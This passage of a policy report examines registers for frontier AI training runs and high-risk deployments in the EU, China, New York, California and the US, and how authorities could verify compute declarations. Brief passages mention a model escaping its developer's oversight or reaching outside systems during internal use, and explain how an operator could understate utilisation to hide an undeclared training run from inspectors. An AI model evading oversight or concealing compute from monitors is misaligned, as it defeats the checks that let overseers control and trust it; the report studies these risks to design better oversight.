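Supporters of notice before release argue that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to recall a model from the market. A company that serves its model online can comply by switching off access, but a company that has published the weights cannot shut off the copies others have downloaded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes monitoring every running copy of a model as critical to many policy goals, and identifies keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre as the promising approach. This is no longer possible once the weights are published. An authority that hears of an open model a month before release can still test it, warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, or ask the developer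 to wait.

Open-source developers can argue that their release adds little danger because a closed model with similar abilities is often on sale already. This is only partly convincing, because the seller of a closed model can block abusive customers and repair its safeguards, while an open-source developer can do neither for copies already downloaded. The fear that a notice rule will turn into licensing is harder to dismiss. If the authority can extend the waiting period whenever it likes, the developer effectively needs its permission to publish. The rule should therefore set a fixed period, after which the developer may publish unless the authority obtains an order under another law.

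The best argument for open weights is that they let outsiders check safety audits. An auditor of a closed model needs the developer to grant access, and everyone else has to rely on the auditor's findings. With open weights, a university in Brazil can run the same tests on the same file as an audit firm in Japan and publish any mistakes it finds. It can also fine-tune the model to see whether the safeguards survive. This would make mutual recognition easier, since a state that doubts a foreign audit could repeat part of it.

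However, an audit examines more than the weights. And if the university finds a dangerous ability after release, it is too late to keep the model from anyone. The developer could get most of the benefit without this risk by giving the weights to several independent groups before publication.

Opponents of registration also warn that it would entrench the large firms, because compliance has fixed costs that barely affect a company with a legal department. Suppose filing and legal advice cost 200,000 dollars. That is a fifth of the compute bill for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.14% of the roughly 139 million dollar bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Since open models give customers an alternative to closed ones, a rule that discouraged small developers would also protect the largest companies from competition. This argument is strong against low thresholds but very weak against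 a short form required only at 10^26. It still has some force at 10^25, where a run costs about 14 million dollars, because a research consortium might reach that figure.

### Proposals that would reach ordinary research

Some treaty proposals have much lower thresholds because they are meant to stop development, and registration is only a means to that end. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP, on the grounds that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. It would also have regulated runs above a lower "danger threshold". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those by Miotti and by Aguirre would regulate training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit it above 10^25. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest thresholds, requiring approval above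 10^22 and prohibiting training above 10^24.

Under that draft, the 8-billion-parameter model would be legal but closely supervised. The developer would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all its training code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to consent in writing before training began. With 12 billion parameters and the same data, the run would take 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal. A model with 1 billion parameters would need approval once its training data exceeded about 1.7 trillion tokens. By the paper's figures, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which at 2 dollars per chip-hour costs some 5,600 dollars, an amount a doctoral student could spend on one experiment.

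The fine-tuning run in the example would need no approval. A larger one might, since training a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a university department may. By contrast, President Biden's revoked order set its reporting threshold for data centres at 10^20 operations a second, according to Caputo. That is about 100,000 H100s.

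Publishing code would also become risky. The draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose training, make it much cheaper or allow it to run outside monitored sites. Much ordinary machine-learning research aims to make training cheaper. Governments could not allow research in the prohibited category to be funded, taught or published. Specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling would remain unrestricted, and the technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations.

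Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary because they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their conclusion follows if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades. A register meant only to show governments who is training the largest models does not need such low thresholds.

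Even a modest scheme may have to include checks on some smaller facilities, because a state could spread a secret training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart mention clusters of about 5,000 chips as possible parts of such a run. A cluster of that size costs more than 150 million dollars at the 2025 price of an H100, so checking such clusters would still not affect hobbyists or most universities.

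### Drafting a narrow rule

The duty to register should fall on whoever trained the model or had it trained. The European Commission already follows this principle for model providers. An organisation that develops a model and uploads it to another's repository remains the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Hosts should not have to investigate what people upload, because they seldom know how much compute went into it.

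Users should have no duties either, which rules out the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues to make using an unregistered model unlawful. Under the EU rules, if a developer outside Europe clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. A start-up could inherit duties for a model whose training it knows little about. A treaty could avoid this by tying registration to the training run, whose location doesn't depend on where the model is sold.

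Research needs some protection from the registration rules, but a general research exemption would be too wide. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The same wording in a register of training runs would exempt nearly every frontier model during the months when notice is most useful. A safer rule would exempt all training below the threshold, whatever its purpose, and would not treat people who test or fine-tune existing models as their developers.

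Developers also need to know that the threshold will not change without warning. The European Commission must adjust the EU figure when technology requires it, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Such emergency powers make sense for a ban on dangerous training, but the operators of a register have time to publish their reasons, consult developers and give several months' notice. Anyone who has already started a run below the old threshold should be allowed to finish it without filing, up to a fixed date so that nobody prolongs a run to escape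 the new rule.

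## What a developer files before and during a training run

A developer whose run is above the threshold would have to file more than once, because the facts change between the first plan and the finished model. No law in force covers all of these filings. The European Union requires a notice about a model, New York registers companies, and a US federal duty to report planned training lapsed in 2025. McKernon and colleagues drew up a detailed form, but it is for finished models.

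### From first notice to closure

The sequence below combines these duties and proposals into one life cycle for a training run. The deadlines are only illustrative.

| Step | Who files | What | When | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer, while each data-centre operator confirms its share | Contact, planned compute and dates, sites, security, planned tests | 30 days before the start | Issue a number, ask questions, tell the host states |
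| Update | Developer | New total, site, date or owner, with the reason | Within 14 days of a material change | Compare with the operators' figures, ask for better security |
| Completion | Developer | Actual compute, parameters, data, test results | After pretraining, and again before first use, including use by staff | Check the arithmetic, ask for an audit if the law provides for one |
| Correction | Developer or operator | The wrong entry, the right one and the cause | On discovery | Accept it, or impose a fine |
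| Closure | Developer or new owner | Abandonment, sale, withdrawal or deletion | Within 30 days | Archive the record and keep the right to ask questions |

McKernon and colleagues report that US companies must register a drug before clinical trials, a pesticide before manufacture and a nuclear facility from the design phase. For AI, they recommend registration only before public deployment, because early figures are unreliable and many models are never released. They acknowledge that a model can cause harm before then, if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during testing. Unreliable figures are a smaller problem if the first notice contains estimates and the developer has to update them.

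Fixed dates alone are a poor trigger for updates. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a run like that could begin and end between two of the twice-yearly confirmations that McKernon and colleagues propose. They reject quarterly reports as a constant burden that would add little safety information. They are probably right about finished models, whose details change slowly, but not about training runs.

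McKernon and colleagues would require a complete new filing for any new version of a registered model whose parameters, compute or training data exceed those of the most capable earlier version by 20%. For smaller increases, the developer would usually report only the version's name. If each small increase raises the baseline, a developer could double compute through four 19% increases without filing in full again. Measuring increases from the last complete filing would prevent this. Applied to a run in progress, the same test would require a developer who had declared 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to file again before exceeding 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

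When the run is complete, the authority can check the developer's figures against one another. McKernon and colleagues would accept an error of 10% in parameters and compute and 5% in training tokens. In the earlier example, 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens implied 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and these errors widen that to between 5.1 and 6.9 × 10^25. If the developer reports 9 × 10^25, the rest may have gone to reinforcement learning or a restart after a crash, and the authority can ask which. Near the threshold, a developer with a true total of 1.05 × 10^26 could report 0.95 × 10^26 and stay within the 10% margin, so a developer should register if the upper end of its estimate reaches the threshold.

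The penalty for a false entry has to be large enough to matter to a frontier company. New York's statute allows a penalty of 1,000 dollars for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Over a year that comes to 365,000 dollars, about a quarter of one percent of the estimated 139 million dollar cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. Certain misleading statements carry larger penalties, of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a share of annual turnover or a fixed daily amount. Whatever the size of the fine, a developer that promptly reports its own mistake should pay little or nothing, because otherwise it has a reason to hide the mistake.

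Closed records should stay on file because an inspector may need them years later. A developer that abandons a run may still have saved copies of the half-trained model, which it can sell or use to resume training. Nobody can prove that every copy of a finished model is gone either, so the reliability of a deletion statement depends on the company making it. New York requires developers to keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years, according to National Law Review.

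### What belongs on the form

McKernon and colleagues want the form to contain only what the authority needs. The table gives an assessment of the main fields they propose, along with some details they would leave out.

| Field | Use to the authority | Commercial sensitivity | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and contacts | Shows who is responsible | Low | Low, unless it names staff with access to the weights |
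| Training compute | Shows whether the run is above the threshold, helps forecasting | Moderate | Could encourage rivals to race |
| Parameters, total and active | Cross-checks the compute figure | Moderate | Could encourage rivals to race |
| Amount and types of data | Flags biological or chemical data | High for exact sources, which the form omits | Low for broad categories |
| Architecture | Explains why models with equal compute differ | Very high | Could help others build a similar model |
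| Hardware | Shows capacity and who supplied it | High | An address could help a saboteur or spy |
| Security measures | Shows how easily a thief could take the weights | Moderate | Could guide an attacker |
| Evaluation results | Shows known dangers | Moderate | Could show how to get harmful help from the model |

Architecture, the model's internal design, is the hardest item to justify requiring on the form. McKernon and colleagues ask for the general type, the number and types of layers, and any major departure from standard designs. They concede that officials will struggle to verify these descriptions and that developers will have reason to keep them vague. An auditor could instead examine the design on the company's premises, so no copy would enter a government database.

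Evaluation results are useful but dangerous to store. The proposed form asks for methods and scores, results for individual test questions where possible, and successful attempts to get around the model's safeguards. An attacker could use the last two as instructions. The register would need only a summary and the name of whoever holds the details.

McKernon and colleagues recommend collecting the total speed of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider, but not the hardware's location, because they see no immediate advantage to officials that would justify the risk. That makes sense for a register of finished models. But if a register of training runs is meant to support inspections, somebody has to know where each run is taking place. The host government could hold the address and put only a site code in the record that other countries see.

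### The duties in law

The two-week notification deadline in the EU's AI Act runs from the day a model meets the compute threshold or the day the provider learns that it will. The 100,000-chip cluster passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the third day of its 29-day run. A company that counted from that day could notify as late as day 17, while one that counted from the day it booked the chips would usually have to notify before training began. A recital in the Act supports the earlier date, on the grounds that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends that they will reach the threshold.

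The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, but the Act does not require a full description of the run. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. There appears to be no public count of the notices so far.

The lapsed American rules came closer to registering runs. According to McKernon and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report planned and ongoing training of powerful models with possible military uses. Developers also had to report how they protected the training process and the model's weights, who owned the weights, and the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. Belfield (2024) adds that companies had to report large data centres and large foreign jobs on American-owned cloud computers.

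In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on these activities. Each report would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months, so even a run lasting a few weeks would normally have been reported before it began. At that time, no existing model had reached the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to McKernon and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised the rule. A draft federal bill, GAAIA, would bring back some federal reporting. The Institute for Law & AI compares the bill's transparency and incident-reporting duties to those of California and New York, neither of which requires notice of each run.

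New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register before 1 January 2027. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Companies also name three contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. They renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially.

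New York also requires a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models, which gives the state some information about models that the public cannot use. National Law Review reports that the summary is normally due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a company finished a model on 2 January and let its staff use it immediately, the summary would be due on 30 April, almost four months later.

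It is too early to judge how well registration works in New York because the law is not yet in force. It will require the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The office is also very new. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of its first full-time employee.

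American states have put more effort into making developers publish documents than into registering training runs. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with Illinois adding independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage severe risks. New York also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. These documents may give a lot of detail about a company's methods or a finished model, but they don't give notice of a training run.

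Suppose a company starts three large training runs in a year, abandons one and turns the other two into products. New York would have one statement about the company. A register of deployed models would list the two products but not the abandoned run, although the half-trained model may still be on the company's computers. Of these records, only a register of training runs would include all three runs.

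### A run in several countries

Suppose a company based in country A rents 60,000 chips in country B and 40,000 in country C, and plans to sell the model in country D. All four countries have a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. With the chips from the earlier example, the whole run takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and lasts about 43 days. The site in B contributes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the site in C contributes 6 × 10^25.

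If companies register in the country where they have their headquarters, that country receives one filing for the whole run and can fine the company if the filing is false. But it has no inspectors in the other countries where the run takes place, and those countries' privacy laws may stop data-centre operators from handing over customer records. The company could also train through a subsidiary in a country with no register.

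Registration by chip location brings in the operators, who can confirm how much computing they sold. But neither site reaches the threshold, so neither B nor C receives a filing. Lowering the threshold for operators to 10^25 would cover both sites, but it would also cover ordinary business. If the 60,000 chips in B were used to process customers' questions, they would reach that total in about five days. A better rule would count the whole run wherever it takes place and require the customer to tell each operator the total.

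Registration in the country where a model is sold is the easiest to enforce, because that country can keep an unregistered model off its market. But the country may learn of the training run only when the company wants to sell the model, months after training, and never learns of it if only the company's staff use the model. The New York law applies on several grounds, since it covers large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state.

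Under a single shared filing, the company registers once with A and receives a number for the run. The operators in B and C report their totals under that number, and the authorities check that 9 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 add up to what the company declared. D gets a short notice at the start and a fuller record when the model goes on sale. McKernon and colleagues suggest a similar system for models, in which countries recognise one another's registrations and perhaps later adopt a common register.

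Of the four, only the shared filing gives every country involved some information early and lets someone compare the company's figures with the operators'. The countries must agree on fields, deadlines, how to count compute, and who enforces which rules. For example, A could punish false filings, while B and C could punish operators who switch on the chips without a valid number. The main drawback is that a leak in one member country could expose records from all the others.

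### Access and security

Even a short notice reveals when a company's next model is likely to appear, and a shared register would hold the plans of all the leading developers in one place. Governments have a mixed record of protecting sensitive data and sites. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China obtained 22.1 million records, and a break-in by a nun and two other pacifists at a facility that held 100 tons of enriched uranium.

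Registers usually protect confidential details by giving different people access to different parts of the record. McKernon and colleagues would let the public check only whether a developer has registered a particular model, and reserve the rest for approved officials. An international register would need more levels of access. Partner governments could see the run's number, total compute, approximate dates and host countries, while the home authority kept the full form and inspectors got the site details for the case they were working on. The EU's chemicals register similarly publishes a substance's classification but not its full composition or how companies make it.

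A developer can also commit itself to a document without handing it over. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. The developer files the string before training and keeps the document. If a dispute arises, the developer hands over the document, and officials recompute the string to check that nobody has altered the text.

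The document has to include a long random number, because outsiders could otherwise guess short entries. If the only unknown is a compute figure between 1.0 × 10^26 and 9.9 × 10^26, in steps of 0.1 × 10^26, a laptop can try all 90 possibilities in an instant. Using separate strings for the site list, the architecture and the data sources lets the developer reveal one of these items without the others.

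Hashing shows only that the document hasn't changed since it was filed, but the developer may have lied in the original. The developer may also claim to have lost the document, so the law should treat failure to produce it as a false filing. Officials can't act on information they can't read, so the home authority needs the contact, the planned compute and the dates in plain text, and the host government needs the address.

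### From filing to permission

Opponents of registration fear it will turn into licensing, and some of its supporters give them reason to. Belfield expects notice requirements to become requirements for prior approval, and would let companies accumulate the chips for a frontier run only if they submit to oversight. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and mandatory off switches among the later rules it could support.

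They reply that licensing would be premature while tests cannot show that a model is safe. This is a good argument today, but it will weaken as the tests improve.

A register can also turn into a licence without a new law. This could happen if operators may not switch on the chips until the developer has a registration number, and the authority can withhold that number while it considers the filing incomplete. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost 4.8 million dollars a day, so the developer would have a strong incentive to accept whatever an official suggested.

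A registry can avoid becoming an approval system by issuing the number automatically on submission and dealing with gaps in the filing through questions and fines while the run goes ahead. Any power to approve runs should then require separate legislation, with published criteria and a right of appeal. New York's rule that large developers need a current statement before they develop a frontier model comes close to an approval requirement, but it sets no safety test. The drawback of automatic numbers is that an official who reads an alarming notice cannot stop the run under the registration law and needs a court order or emergency powers from elsewhere.

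## Registering high-risk deployments

A register of training runs records who made a model but not how people use it. The same model can write restaurant menus, rank job applicants or control a power company's computers. Its training compute is identical in all three cases, but a mistake can deprive an applicant of a job or a city of electricity. A deployment register therefore has to record how people use the model and what it has permission to do.

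### Sensitive uses, powerful releases and internal use

European law applies the term "high-risk" mainly to AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. A model much smaller than a frontier model can still rank job applicants unfairly. The harm falls on individuals, who may never learn that software played a part in the decision.

In debates about frontier AI, a high-risk deployment usually means the release of a highly capable model. The danger comes from what any of its users might do with it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and no one could predict that danger from a list of sensitive uses.

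"High-risk deployment" can also mean internal use with broad permissions. A developer may let a new model write code, start experiments and work on the company's own servers months before releasing it to customers. If the model behaves badly during that time, it could damage those servers or reach outside systems.

These deployments call for different filings. Job applicants benefit from a public entry that names the hiring tool, and the provider can file it when the product is ready. Notice of a powerful model's release has to arrive early enough for tests and should be mostly confidential. For internal use, the developer should file when the model receives its permissions and would have to file again if those permissions were widened.

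### The EU database

The AI Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a system for any of these uses must register itself and the system before selling it or putting it into service. This applies even if the provider builds the system for its own use, so a supermarket chain that builds a tool to rank its job applicants must register it. An organisation that uses someone else's system must register its use only if it is a public body or acts for one. If a hundred private employers and one city council buy the same hiring tool, the database will list the tool and the council's use of it, but not the employers' use.

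Most of the database will be public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces part of the original form, which includes fields for the countries where the system is available, the provider's declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the instructions for use.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The records in that section are shorter and omit the description of the system's data and operating logic. Information about tests in real-world conditions is also closed to the public unless the provider agrees to publish it. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water,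 gas, heating or electricity go into national registers instead. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the database will not contain them.

A provider can claim that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, for example because the system only carries out a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and still register. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council restored it. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes the registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removes the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the form. The public will normally see which exemption the provider claimed,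 but not why. National authorities can request the full assessment, so the simpler form mostly disadvantages journalists, researchers and the people affected.

The Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, but it did not postpone the article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. However, Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reports that the Commission will not establish the database until the second half of 2027. A trial version, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is online and labelled "POC". Companies also have a legal argument for waiting,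 because the Omnibus postponed the provisions that define a high-risk system.

Many older systems may never appear in the database. A system already on the market before the new dates comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring system sold before December 2027, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Critics also fear that companies will rush risky products to market before the deadline. The EU could have required older systems to register without imposing the other duties on them. A short database entry would have burdened companies that built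 their products in good faith much less than having to redesign those products.

Authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a registered system that breaks the rules. If the same corporate group makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office is usually the system's only supervisor. In that case, a national authority that finds a suspicious entry must ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

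### China's filings for public services

China decides which services must register mainly by their influence on the public. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to file if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider submits the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the entry and issues a number, which the provider must display.

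Since August 2023, generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, have also had to pass a security assessment if they can influence opinion in the same way. In practice, the company first tests its own model and sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office. Officials there run their own tests and forward the file to the national regulator. A developer that builds an application on a model that has already completed this procedure can usually use a shorter provincial registration.

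The tests are unusually specific. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements that list 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. These requirements later became the basis for a national standard. The company must draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making the model refuse everything.

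By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 238 of them during that year, according to the Cyberspace Administration. Provincial offices had registered another 105 applications. The national total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These are counts of services, and one company may have several, so they cannot be compared with estimates of the number of frontier models.

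The filings identify a responsible company for each service and let the government check content before the public sees it, so they serve censorship as well as consumer protection and security. Although Chinese law calls the procedure a filing, a company that must pass an assessment before launch is effectively applying for a licence. The 2023 rules do not apply to a developer that offers nothing to the public in China, so a powerful model used only by the developer's own staff needs no generative AI filing.

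### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The United States has no federal register of deployments. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". The tests behind that decision are classified. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak cyber skills would not be covered.

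A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The government helps choose those partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have it. Suppose a developer plans to release the model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Government testers could start on 1 September, three months before the public release, though the developer's staff may already have used the model all summer.

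The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but agencies cannot use the order as authority to require licences. If the testers find a serious problem, they can warn the developer and prepare defences, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

TechTarget questions whether access will remain voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts, since a company could reasonably worry that refusing would count against its bid. That worry may persuade the largest developers, which often sell to government, to grant access, but it would not affect a developer that doesn't want government contracts. Voluntary access also lets a developer withdraw when its model is most worrying, so it is a poor basis for a register that other countries are supposed to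 rely on.

### Reports on internal use

California's SB 53 comes closest to registering what a developer does with a model before release. A large frontier developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The public-records law does not cover these summaries. New York requires similar quarterly summaries.

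These reports describe risk in general and do not list deployments. The developer doesn't have to notify the state when it gives a model new permissions, or report how many copies are running and which systems they can reach. As in New York, months can pass before the state learns of a change. SB 53 sets shorter deadlines for serious incidents, which the developer must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

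European law is less clear about internal use. The AI Act exempts research before market release and places most of its duties for general-purpose models on companies that sell or supply them. Helping a developer's own engineers write code is also not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. A developer that uses a frontier model this way and has no plans to release it could argue that it has nothing to file in the EU.

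A register of internal use would need a narrow trigger, because developers test many versions of a model and change permissions constantly. One option is to require developers to file an entry the first time a model above the compute threshold can act without step-by-step human approval on systems that store model weights or control training. The entry would name the model, the date, the systems it can reach, the monitoring in place and the person who can shut the model down. Later versions with the same permissions could share the entry.

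A detailed record of permissions could help attackers, so the register should hold only broad categories, such as "can start training runs". Outsiders also cannot tell whether an entry is true, which is a harder problem. An audit could compare the entry with the developer's access logs, but until one is done the state would depend on the developer's honesty.

### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Trigger | Timing | Public access | Power to stop a deployment |
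|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | A use on the Annex III list | Before sale or first use | Most entries, but not police and migration systems | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall under the Act |
| China's generative AI filing | A public service that can influence opinion | Before launch, in practice | Name of the service and its provider, but not the test file | Regulators can refuse the filing or suspend the service |
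| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | None for the classified tests | None under the order |
| California SB 53 on internal use | Developer above the compute and revenue thresholds | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | The safety framework, but not the risk summaries | None in the reporting duty, though the state can seek penalties for violations |

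No arrangement covers all three meanings of high-risk deployment. A hiring tool can appear in the EU database without anyone learning how capable its underlying model is. American testers can examine that model's cyber skills without knowing that a border agency in Europe uses it. Including the model's version and the number of its training run in each record would be enough to let officials connect the records. A single international form for everything would be a mistake, since a hiring tool and an experimental coding agent have little in common apart from the model.

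### What another country could use

The most useful facts for a foreign government are the developer's contact details, the model's version, the release date and whether users can download the weights. Other countries also need to know if the developer or an authority withdraws the model. Governments can use these facts whatever their own laws say about hiring or political speech. The EU's public entries will show whether a system is still on the market, and a regulator in Brazil will be able to read them without a treaty. It will be harder to trace a system whose provider claims an exemption, because the Omnibus removed the list of countries from the form those providers fill in.

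Results on dangerous capabilities would also be useful everywhere, since a model that can break into a bank in Ohio can probably break into one in Japan. But the American results are classified, and the order provides for sharing them with developers and researchers, not foreign governments. A developer could offer another government similar access to the model. Otherwise, that government would need a short confidential summary of which dangers the testers examined and whether they found a serious one.

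Much of the rest is specific to local law. A European declaration of conformity is a provider's claim that it meets European requirements, and a Chinese pass mark depends partly on whether a model follows Chinese rules on political speech. A Canadian official could not learn from either whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. China's public list could still help that official identify the company behind a service and contact it.

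When a company uses a model internally, other countries need incident reports more than quarterly summaries. If a model in a Californian company's test environment reaches a hospital network in France, the French authorities need to know within hours when it happened, which systems were affected and which version of the model was involved. The company's general assessment of catastrophic risk can wait until the hospital's computers are working again.

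## Checking declarations and finding undeclared runs

An authority that receives a filing has to find out whether it is true, and whether anyone else is training a large model without filing. Inspectors checking a declared run have an address, a number of chips and a set of records, while a search for an undeclared run may start with only an unexplained electricity bill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem in the same way. It points out that a state that wants to cheat will choose the route with the weakest checks, so accurate accounts of declared sites are of little use if the state can operate a large hidden one.

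### Compute accounting at declared sites

Compute accounting compares the work a site's chips could have done with the work its operator has declared. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period to get a ceiling in chip-hours. They convert each declared training run from FLOP into chip-hours and subtract it, along with other declared uses such as serving customers. The operator has to explain any remaining chip-hours.

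Suppose inspectors are checking a 90-day period at a site with 100,000 H100-class chips. The site can supply at most 216 million chip-hours in that time. The operator declares a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 70 million chip-hours of serving customers, and 22 million chip-hours of small experiments, repairs and idle time. The inspectors don't know the training run's utilisation, so they try three possible values.

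| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours for the declared run | Unexplained chip-hours | What the unexplained hours could compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 119 million | 5 million | 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 104 million | 20 million | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 45% | 93 million | 31 million | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

At 35% utilisation, the unexplained chip time is too short for a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 45%, it is enough for a run five times that size, but not for one at the American threshold of 10^26. A developer hiding a run would have a reason to report a low figure, because the declared run would then appear to need more time. If the developer reports 35% but achieves 45%, it hides about 26 million chip-hours, enough for 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

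The error also grows with the operator's size. A company with a million such chips can perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, so 1% of its chip time is enough for a run three times the European threshold.

Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the uncertainty by fitting power meters and other sensors in the data centre. Inspectors would then check whether declared jobs ran more slowly than they should, whether the chips used more electricity than those jobs needed, and whether the detailed pattern of power use matched those jobs. They could learn how fast a job should run by repeating a small part of it on chips they control. Baker and colleagues still expect an appreciable error. They think the method suits an agreement that can tolerate a small fraction of computing going undeclared, which becomes harder to tolerate as better algorithms achieve more with each chip-hour.

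Some of the declared work has nothing to do with AI. Anyone can confirm the output of cryptocurrency mining quickly, but a weather simulation is harder to check. Inspectors might reasonably ask for an explanation if an AI company declared that it had used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

### Re-running parts of the training

Chip-hours show how much computation took place, but not which data went into a model or whether the developer left out a training stage. To check those, inspectors need a training record of the settings, the data in the order the program used it, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. They choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

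Re-running a random sample of the recorded intervals takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose the record has 10,000 intervals and 5% of them are false. Re-running 60 random intervals takes 0.6% of the original compute and finds at least one false interval with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only ten intervals are false, the probability falls to about 6%.

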